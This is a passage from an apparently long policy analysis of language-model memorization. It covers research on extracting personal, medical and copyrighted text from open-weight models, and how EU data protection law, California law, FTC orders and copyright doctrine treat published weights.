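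A person whose details appear only once in the training data is much safer on average, but the average is a poor guide to any one person's risk. If a model memorized one in 100,000 of the email addresses in the Pile, it would still expose 126 addresses.

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for such exceptions in Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, another model with public training data. They selected complex passages that each model had been trained on only once, early in training, and tested the model on them at later checkpoints. The models had memorized very few of these passages, but some that seemed to disappear as training went on later came back, though the model hadn't been trained on them again. The researchers could also bring some back by adding small random changes to the weights, which anyone with a downloaded copy can do.

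Other people's data can also affect whether a record leaks. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each only once. They prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text at each of ten checkpoints. Some addresses that they couldn't extract at first became extractable after the model trained on similar ones. For example, an address for one John might become extractable after the model trained on addresses for other Johns. In further runs, the researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that stretch of training, they could extract only 10 of the 177 addresses.

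How easily text can be extracted also depends on when it appears in training. *Hubble* found that text inserted late in pre-training was easier to extract, and *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports the same for data introduced in the final phase, even when the model had seen it fewer times. The same experiments showed that averaging the weights of several models often made text easier to extract than it was from any one of them. Developers who average weights should test the averaged model, because tests on the originals may miss some leakage.

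### Models trained on health records

Models trained on web data mostly leak text that was once online, but a model trained on hospital records can leak facts that were never public.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models to diagnose diseases, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models became better at diagnosis but also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US health privacy rules cover. The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found that 98 contained other potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses, treatments and family relationships.

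They also tested Me-LLaMA, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text, including intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III dataset. Its memorization rate for 50-token passages from those records was 5.41 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for ordinary Llama 2. Later training doesn't reliably remove memorized text. After fine-tuning on new tasks, medical models still retained up to 87 percent of what they had memorized.

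Much of this memorization is harmless or even useful. Li and colleagues call it beneficial when a model recalls drug instructions or clinical guidelines, uninformative when it repeats boilerplate, and harmful when it reproduces patients' details. Of 400 memorized passages they reviewed from a set of clinical guidelines, 192 were standard disclaimers. A hospital that looked only at the overall memorization rate could misjudge the danger to patients.

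Harmful memorization is harder to tell from useful knowledge when a model predicts a diagnosis instead of reciting text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, the same prediction suggests that the model has memorized that patient's record.

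Researchers developed six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on public hospital records that consist of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. In the most direct test, they gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated hundreds of continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30 percent of the continuations. They flagged nobody when the model had only the patient's age. When it had the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72 percent of those flags were correct.

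A model can correctly predict a patient's diagnosis without leaking that patient's data. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt revealed little except a history of falls. To distinguish inference from memorization, the researchers changed only the patient's age. If a small change made the prediction disappear, they concluded that the model had memorized the individual. A prediction of hepatitis C persisted across similar ages, which suggests that it reflected a general pattern.

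This test can give the wrong answer, because age really does affect the risk of many diseases. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on fine-tuned medical models, sets out a stricter definition that compares models trained with and without the record:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}[M(A(S'),x)]$$

Here x is the record, A(S) is the model that results from training on dataset S, and M measures how well that model predicts the record. 𝔼 is an average over many training sets, which include x in the first term and leave it out in the second. If models trained without the 48-year-old's record predict alcohol abuse just as often as models trained with it, the prediction is an inference about people like that patient. This comparison is expensive because it requires training many models.

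Tonekaboni and colleagues also looked separately at patients over 85 and at patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, because a leaked record is easier to trace to someone in a small group. They found two worrying cases among the patients with rare diagnoses, but in both, the diagnosis in the prompt already strongly implied the sensitive condition.

Their results are fairly reassuring about an attacker who knows only a patient's age. But they cover one model, and the tests assume that the attacker can only send it prompts. The Yale results are more worrying because those models were trained on written records and reproduced identifying details. An earlier team trained BERT, an older language model, on clinical notes and largely failed to extract such details from it, but the team used only simple techniques.

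### When the data was already public

A common objection is that most of the personal data researchers recover was already on the open web. The objection is strong for OLMo, because anyone can download Dolma and search it for phone numbers, which is far easier than prompting the model. It also holds for a shop's phone number or a professor's office email address, because a search engine will find the current version, whereas a model may give an old one or make one up. *On the Privacy of LLMs* points out that a model asked to complete "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists.

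The argument is weaker for the many open-weight models whose developers keep the training data private. Their weights may preserve a page that its owner has since deleted, as GPT-2's did. Web archives often have copies of deleted pages too, but a website or an archive can remove a person's old address on request, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights.

When Borkar and colleagues removed some people's email addresses from the training data and retrained the model, other people's addresses became extractable. A developer who honors a deletion request in the next version therefore needs to test again whether other people's data can be extracted from that version.

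Collecting scattered data in one place also makes it easier to find. Rabin and colleagues gave this reason for reporting their findings to Ai2, even though everything in Dolma was already public. Programmers often publish keys by accident, and a key buried in an obscure project may go unnoticed for years. A model can expose the key by suggesting it to a programmer who never visited that project. The owner can cancel a key after learning of the leak, which isn't possible with personal information such as a medical diagnosis.

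Even personal data that is easy to find can cause harm when a model repeats it out of context. Carlini and colleagues, for example, extracted contact details from GPT-2 that their owner had posted for a software project. If a model puts such a phone number into sample code for an unrelated program, strangers may call it. This kind of disclosure was rare in OLMo's answers to ordinary problems, and none of the answers contained a secret key.

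The objection fails for confidential hospital records because they were never public. Li and colleagues published their code but released only models trained on public datasets.

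## How data protection law treats published weights

Before publishing a model trained on hospital records or other personal data, a developer in the European Union has to consider whether the weights themselves are personal data. If they are, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to them, so the developer needs a legal basis for publishing them, companies that download them take on their own duties, and people can ask to have their details erased. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR still covers collecting the training data and training the model, but not the weights.

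The GDPR is binding, as are the EU Court of Justice's judgments interpreting it. Most of the detail on how the law applies to AI models comes from regulators' guidance, which courts can reject.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the holder of the information, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside this definition. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that such a model does not always fall outside it, and that authorities have to assess each model individually.

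A model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate them contains personal data by design. A general language model has no such purpose, but the EDPB considers that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in its weights. Nobody can read a name in the weights, but information can relate to a person even in a format that only a machine can read. Information extracted from the model can also be personal data even if it is inaccurate.

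The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average extraction rate isn't enough if one person's data is much easier to extract. The EDPB gives no numerical threshold, so a developer can't tell whether a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a phone number is insignificant.

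Publishing a model's weights makes the test for anonymity harder to pass. The assessment has to cover direct access to the model, and the EDPB notes that measures applied to outputs may not work against someone with that access. It also expects authorities to distinguish between an internal model that only employees can reach and a public one that an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. Weights that are anonymous inside a company could therefore become personal data on release.

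A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB would like authorities to see reports of who tested the model, when and how, along with the ratio of training data to weights and estimates of the likelihood of re-identification. Passing tests against well-known attacks doesn't prove that the model resists other attacks. If the authority can't confirm that the developer's measures worked, it can find that the developer breached the GDPR's binding duty to demonstrate compliance.

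The EDPB addressed the opinion to the national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it. The opinion doesn't bind developers or courts, but it has more force than ordinary guidance. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, if an authority doesn't follow such an opinion, the European Commission or another authority concerned can refer the matter to the EDPB, whose decision then binds that authority.

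### Hamburg's case that weights contain no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), is not binding, but it makes the most detailed case for treating weights as anonymous.

The Hamburg data protection authority mainly argues that tokens and the relationships between them don't point to a particular person. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments contains information about her. Training then captures how tokens relate to one another. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would give *Mühe*, "effort"), but this is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because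 they point to a particular person or to something a person owns. Hamburg sees no such link in tokens or their relationships, so in its view an attacker's skill makes no difference.

Hamburg's data protection authority also argues that extraction is too laborious to count as a means reasonably likely to be used. It takes expertise and time, and attackers need the original training data to confirm that a result is real. The $200 Nasr and colleagues spent querying ChatGPT didn't include their own work or the comparison with nine terabytes of web text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also break German criminal law.

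If Hamburg's data protection authority is right, a company can store a language model on its server without any data protection consequences. Unlawful training by the developer would not make the company's use unlawful, and people's rights of access, correction and erasure would apply only to the system's inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority took a similar view of models in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports.

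The argument about effort fits query services better than published weights. Someone who samples from a downloaded base model probably isn't bypassing any safeguard, because the developer has published the whole model. They can also use the weights to compute exact token probabilities, which help distinguish memorized text from invented text. An attacker who extracts a phone number can check it by calling, without needing the training data.

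Hamburg's argument about tokens is more fundamental because it doesn't depend on how difficult extraction is. But a compressed file also breaks up names, and a compressed list of patients is still personal data. Hamburg distinguishes models from encrypted text because a key restores the text completely, while nothing restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but the GDPR protects information about each person, not only complete datasets. If a model given the opening of a web page assigns one person's address a far higher probability than any other address, its weights contain information about that person as well as about the German language. The EDPB's position is therefore stronger, at least for text that a model has memorized. Hamburg itself advises organizations to guard against extraction.

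### Whose ability to identify people counts

In September 2025, the Court of Justice issued a binding judgment in *EDPS v SRB* on data that identifies people only when combined with a separate key. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court accepted that the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another that cannot realistically identify the people concerned.

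The judgment is weak support for treating weights as anonymous for most of the people who download them. The agency in that case kept the list that matched codes to names, whereas a memorized email often contains the name itself, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can try to extract it. The judgment could help the developer of a model such as EHRMamba2, whose training records consist of medical codes, because an attacker would need other information to work out which patient a record described.

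The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat information as personal data for a recipient who may have realistic means of identifying people. If an organization is reasonably likely to pass information to such a recipient, that information indirectly becomes personal data for the organization too. A developer who publishes weights makes them available to everyone, including people with the skills to extract training data from them.

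These guidelines are a draft that the EDPB adopted for public consultation on July 7, 2026, so the final wording may differ. They update the 2014 advice that Opinion 28/2024 relied on.

The draft describes two ways to assess whether data is anonymous. Under the contextual approach, the answer depends on what each relevant person or organization could realistically do. Under the simplified approach, it depends on whether anyone at all could identify people with the data. The simplified approach is easier and safer to apply, but it can lead a developer to treat data as personal when it legally isn't. The choice of approach can change the result when a hospital shares a data table with one research institute, but it makes little difference for published weights, since anyone can be a recipient. The EDPB's list of people to consider includes journalists, unethical companies, intelligence agencies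 and criminals, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A clause in the model's licence that forbids extraction doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection.

### The three criteria applied to a model

Under either approach, the draft tests data against three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no combination of attributes that is unique to one person.
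- **No Linkage:** nobody can match records in the data with records about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

The third criterion is the most important for AI models. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data under test, and couldn't come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. In the EDPB's example, someone infers from "Green is a popular colour" that a person called Connor likes green. The conclusion is about Connor, but it doesn't come from information about him, so the original statement remains anonymous.

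A developer can test whether an inference depends on someone's record by producing the data again without that record and checking whether the inference still works. Savine's definition of memorization uses the same comparison, but no developer could make it for every person in a large model's training data. A developer can instead try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge. That would work for a diagnosis that follows from the symptoms in the prompt, but not for one that nothing in the prompt suggests.

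The EDPB applies this reasoning to models directly. It mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models, and treats a model as data that represents correlations in the original information. A model fails the criterion if someone can prompt it with what they already know about a person and get something new and meaningful. The attacks on invented biographies in *Hubble* would fit that description if the people were real.

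In one of the EDPB's examples, someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of all employees in a large organization, but only one estimate is reliable and the person can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as identification. This could help developers, because by the same reasoning, a model that produces thousands of plausible phone numbers, of which only one is real, might not count as identification either. With published weights, however, an attacker can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers with those from another model, which may reveal the real one.

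The draft also requires developers to consider later attacks, taking into account "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". The EDPB recommends a safety margin because attackers' abilities change, and it expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal data again, and whoever controls its use is accountable from then on. An organization with a private dataset can reassess it every year and restrict access if necessary, but a developer who publishes weights has to choose the safety margin before release and can't increase it later.

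### How the French authority assesses a model

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has turned the EDPB's opinion into a procedure for developers. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says that anyone who trains a model on personal data should analyse the model's status under the GDPR and keep a record of the analysis. Like the opinion, it is guidance, but CNIL can investigate and sanction companies.

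The developer first looks for warning signs, which include names or exact addresses in the training data, duplicates, rare records, a large number of weights relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and the ability to generate text. CNIL gives the example of a language model trained on huge, unaltered web datasets and concludes that the developer must test it with attacks. Most developers of open-weight language models would probably have to do the same. Neither the absence of warning signs nor the failure of one kind of attack proves that personal data can't be extracted, so developers still have to decide how much testing is enough.

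CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a language model on publicly available data and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public data, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there if it assumes that the reports are just as easy to extract. Or it can continue testing, and if the reports prove harder to extract, it may need fewer safeguards.

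Even if a model contains personal data, use of a query service built on it may fall outside the GDPR if users can't reach the model itself and attacks on the system fail. CNIL would accept access restrictions and changes to outputs as part of the protection. A developer who publishes the weights can't use this option, because users then have direct access to the model.

CNIL also says that if someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer has to decide whether this is a data breach, which it must report within 72 hours if people are at risk. The developer may not be at fault if it analysed the model properly and an unforeseeable advance made the attack possible. Attacks have been improving for years, so few developers could call a somewhat better one unforeseeable. In serious cases, CNIL may require the developer to retrain the model or remove it.

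### The legal basis for publishing

A developer whose weights contain personal data needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Developers often rely on legitimate interest for training, although lawyers have disputed this (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). To use this basis, a developer must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh that interest. The EDPB explains how these conditions apply to AI models.

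The first condition is the easiest to meet. The EDPB accepts developing a chatbot as an example of a legitimate interest, and openness can strengthen the case. CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024) advises considering the potential benefits of open source, such as transparency and peer review. CNIL is more cautious about also publishing the training data, because that can put people at risk.

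Necessity is harder to show. Using personal data isn't necessary if a model without it would serve the same purpose. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones where the content doesn't matter, and says this may be appropriate when training language models. A developer who left thousands of real phone numbers in its training code would struggle to explain why the published model needed them.

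The balance between a developer's interests and people's rights depends on how sensitive the data is and what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted a phone number years ago may not expect a model to store it, and may have forgotten that it is online. The EDPB counts filters and access limits in a developer's favor if later users can't get around them, but a developer can't impose such limits on published weights. Other measures can still help, such as an unconditional opt-out or a waiting period between collecting data and training on it. Both are fully effective only if they are in place before release.

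According to a summary on LexBlog, CNIL's recommended safeguards for open release include transparency, restrictive licences, technical security and measures to help people exercise their rights. Licences are probably the weakest of these against extraction because, although a company with a reputation to protect may obey one, someone looking for a former partner's address would probably ignore it.

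Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless an exception applies, so a legitimate interest isn't enough. The EDPB's opinion doesn't analyse this rule for AI models, but it cites a 2023 judgment against Meta. Under that judgment, if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public about themselves, but it doesn't cover a post about someone else's illness. A strict reading of these rules could make much large-scale web scraping unlawful, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

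### What companies that download the weights must do

If the weights contain personal data, a company that downloads and runs them is responsible for how it uses them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects the company to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation, and it should be more thorough where the risks to people are greater. The developer's unlawful conduct also counts against the company if the company relies on its own legitimate interest as the legal basis for using the model.

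A small company that can't see the training data can do little more than read the documentation and search for rulings. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* contrasts Hamburg's position with the view that a system's provider must always examine how the model was trained, which the law firm says would take considerable effort. Providers of high-risk AI systems must declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat that declaration as conclusive.

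CNIL likewise says that everyone in the chain has obligations, but recognizes that compliance depends heavily on the original developer. It has promised further advice on what those obligations are. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists the treatment of non-anonymous models among the subjects CNIL planned to clarify.

A developer can spare downloaders most of these duties by making the model anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, even if the training was unlawful. Authorities can still penalize the developer for the training, and the GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type in.

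### An erasure request after release

Suppose a woman discovers that a published model can produce her home address when given the first lines of an old web page, and she asks the developer to erase the address. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure in several situations, for example if the developer used the address unlawfully, or if she objects and the developer has no overriding reason to keep it. Hamburg's data protection authority would apply that right to a system's outputs but not to the weights.

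If a person claims that a model has memorized her address, the developer can check by scoring the address with the model. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorized data, with an explanation of how to reproduce it, so that the developer can look for a way to remove it. The developer could then publish a corrected version and withdraw the old one. If it doesn't act, an authority can order it to. The EDPB's opinion says an authority can even order deletion of the whole model, but only if less drastic measures won't work and deletion is proportionate. Authorities can consider the harm to people, the amount of data and the cost of a technical fix.

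Changes a developer makes to its own copy of the weights don't affect the copies that other people have downloaded. Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organization that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who control copies about an erasure request, taking account of cost and available technology. Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer who allowed anonymous downloads doesn't know who the recipients are, so it may be able to do little more than publish a notice.

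| Where the address remains | Who can remove it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Cost of correcting or replacing the model |
| A public download page | The account holder or the hosting site | Others can upload the file again |
| A company's downloaded copy | The company | It may never hear of the request |
| A fine-tuned version | Whoever publishes or runs it | Nobody may have checked whether the address survived |
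| A private person's computer | That person | The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal use |

Fine-tuned versions are a particular difficulty because one popular model can have many descendants. CNIL's *AI* (2026) describes Genmod, a tool that traces them through public records on Hugging Face. A user can start from a model that has memorized personal data and find others that may have inherited it. CNIL released the tool in November 2025 and updated it in August 2026, partly to study how people can exercise their rights over such models.

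Genmod can show the woman which models to check, but not whether a particular descendant still contains her address. Someone would have to test each one, and many may still contain it, because fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove memorized text. The tool also can't find copies that nobody has listed publicly. She has the same legal right as she would against a query service, but in practice she can enforce it only against the copies she can find.

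### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, has not yet changed these rules, because the part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. Another part, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus draft of November 19, 2025 would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, as Millendorf describes. They would have codified the idea that information can be personal for one organization and not for another. One sentence went further than *EDPS v SRB*, providing that information would not become personal for an organization merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This could have helped developers who publish weights argue that the weights were not personal data for them because they could not identify anyone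 themselves, even if downloaders might.

The member states removed this change. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a February 2026 draft had dropped the new definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a May compromise also omitted it. On October 21, the member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for replacing identifiers with codes.

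The Council wants a new article on AI that, as Cornelißen explains, would expressly allow organizations to use personal data without consent to develop and operate AI models, on the basis of legitimate interest. Developers would presumably still have to show necessity and weigh people's rights, because the article refers to the existing legal basis. It would strengthen the case for training more clearly than for publication, since publishing a model's weights isn't obviously part of developing or operating the model.

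*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the position "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to agree on a text. Until then, developers have to work with the current GDPR.

### California and orders to delete models in the United States

American law deals with the question mainly through state privacy statutes and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that Hamburg's paper had intensified an international debate about personal data in models. A month later, California enacted a statute that took the opposite position from Hamburg's.

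California's AB 1008, which took effect on January 1, 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. This is binding law, so a company in California can't argue that information stops being personal because it is stored as weights. Unlike the EDPB's opinion, the statute has no exception for models whose likelihood of revealing personal data is insignificant. Taken literally, it could cover a model that outputs someone's phone number once in a billion tries, though a court might read "capable" more narrowly.

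Other parts of the California act make it much narrower than the GDPR. It applies only to businesses that meet certain size or data-trading thresholds, and it excludes much lawfully public information. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, which leaves out most scraped web pages. A Californian whose address a developer copied from an old website may have no claim, while a European in the same position probably does. If a chatbot company trained on its customers' private conversations and published the weights, customers in both places would have a much better case.

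The Federal Trade Commission has gone further in individual cases by requiring companies to delete models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022, the weight-loss company WW had to delete algorithms derived from data collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial images and any algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

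These orders bind the companies that accepted them but set no general rule for other developers. Unlike the European guidance, they rest on how the companies obtained or used the data, so the Commission didn't have to show that anyone could extract a face or a child's details from the models. A developer could therefore be ordered to delete a model even if it had memorized nothing. None of the three cases involved published weights. If one did, an order could require the developer to take down its own copies and contact known recipients, but it couldn't retrieve the weights from people the developer can't identify.

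## Copyrighted works in published weights

If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads the model may also receive a copy of the novel. The author could then sue over the release itself, without showing that any user had extracted a page. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain copies, and American courts haven't yet decided. The answer depends largely on how much of a particular book a particular model has memorized.

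### How much of a book a model has memorized

Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated by torrent and that several developers used for training. The researchers drew 100 books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including works by authors who were suing Meta, popular titles that they suspected models had memorized more fully, and some obscure ones. The full sample therefore over-represents famous and litigated books.

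Pythia and Meta's Llama models were trained on Books3. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 hadn't disclosed whether they used it, but the researchers concluded from the results that these models had been trained on at least parts of some of the books. For comparison, the researchers used Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books.

For each book, a program calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the second half of a 100-token passage verbatim when given the first half, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. They overlap because outsiders don't know how the developer divided the text during training, and a sentence that seems unmemorized from one starting point may be easy to extract from another a few words later.

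The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. They then worked out how much of the book the extracted passages covered:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{L}\left|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z\ge\tau}\text{span}(z)\right|$$

Here L is the length of the book in characters, p_z is the extraction probability of passage z, and span(z) is the set of characters in that passage's second half. Characters that appear in several extracted passages count only once. Raising the threshold τ from 0.1 percent restricts the count to text that is easier to extract. Extracting a passage takes at most 100 tries on average at a threshold of 1 percent, and at most two at 50 percent.

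The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
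| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books, so proof that a developer used a book is only weak evidence that the model can reproduce it. Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B did, although the two models are almost the same size.

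The comparison tests make coincidence an unlikely explanation. When the researchers tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced only widely repeated quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. They also tested Llama on books published in 2025, after it was trained. In one, a novel by Emily Henry, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the cutoff. Of the roughly 62,000 other passages, the most likely had a one in 10 quadrillion chance of appearing.

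The method behind the 91 percent coverage figure extracts a book in pieces, and each piece requires the real text that comes just before it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a user without the book could get 91 percent of it by asking. For *Harry Potter*, however, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, using a procedure that gives the same output every time.

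### Why the average hides memorized books

Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3 by the usual measure, which averages over random training passages. AI companies have cited such low rates in court as evidence that memorization is a rare "bug".

The same model memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. For more than half of the novel, a user who supplied the preceding text would need no more than four tries on average to get the next passage. But *1984* is one of nearly 200,000 books, so if they were all the same length, memorizing it completely would raise the average by about 0.0005 percentage points. An average of 0.6 percent could mean that the model memorized a page or two from every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest.

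Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 percent on Llama 3.1 70B at the lowest threshold, but many had more than 10 percent. Copyright law generally treats infringement work by work, so the average would be of little use to Orwell's publisher or to a developer who wants to know which authors might sue.

The variation also makes class actions harder. Courts usually require the members of a class to share common questions and injuries, but some authors could show extensive copying and others almost none. Results differ even between books by the same author, including Coates. Cooper and colleagues conclude that each book would need its own test. This could protect developers from one very large claim on behalf of all authors, but not from a suit by the publisher of a single heavily memorized bestseller.

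### Why publishing the weights matters in copyright

Copyright owners control both the copying and distribution of their works. A company may copy a book by training a model that memorizes it. If the company offers the model as a hosted service, the weights stay on its servers and users receive only outputs. If it publishes the weights and they contain a copy of the book, each download may distribute another copy, even if the recipient only wants help with programming.

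Publishing a model's weights could also weaken the developer's defense of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. According to Cooper and colleagues, a model is often an intermediate step toward producing outputs, the overwhelming majority of which don't infringe copyright. But when a company releases the weights, the model itself is the product, so the company may find it harder to rely on earlier cases that excused copying inside a larger process.

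In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court accepted Google's scanning of millions of books for a search engine that showed short snippets. The plaintiffs argued that hackers might steal the scans, but Google could point to the security of its servers, and the court rejected the argument. A developer that has published its weights can't offer the same defense, because anyone can examine them.

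The practical harm may still be small. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use a language model to pirate a novel when there are easier and more effective methods. They also suggest that a court might hold the person who sends thousands of prompts, not the developer, directly responsible for the resulting copy. Neither point would help the developer much if the weights are themselves a copy, since the developer distributed them.

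### Whether weights are a copy

AI companies have argued in court that their models contain only "statistical correlations" between words, not anyone's expression. Authors have described the models as giant copying machines. The results for Llama 3.1 70B fit the companies' description for *Sandman Slim* and the authors' description for *Harry Potter*. Correlations can be specific enough to determine each successive word of an entire book, so a model that contains only statistical correlations can still contain the book.

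Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Weights on a disk fit this definition fairly well. If a model can output a long passage that the prompt didn't supply, the passage must have come from the weights, because a model has no other source. On this view, the copy exists even if nobody has found a practical way to extract it.

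Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a narrower approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find little help in the statute or earlier cases, since courts have never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They consider the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta in Kadrey's lawsuit, but says he had no clients as of July 2026.

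Their prediction is plausible because the predicted approach would let judges treat *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* differently without ruling on the nature of neural networks. It would be awkward for open-weight developers, though, because what counts as straightforward depends on the available tools, which improve after release. Published weights that fall outside the definition of a copy at release could therefore come within it later. For example, a passage with an exact extraction probability of 0.1 percent seems to need a thousand tries, but Cooper and colleagues found in later work that a single run of a better search method can often recover it almost word for word.

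The test might also favor query services. If a provider's filters stopped users from extracting a book from the model, the provider could argue that extraction wasn't straightforward. Someone who downloaded the same model would have no filter to get past. Lemley and Cooper's prediction doesn't settle whether a court would look at the model alone or at the whole service.

### GEMA's cases in Munich

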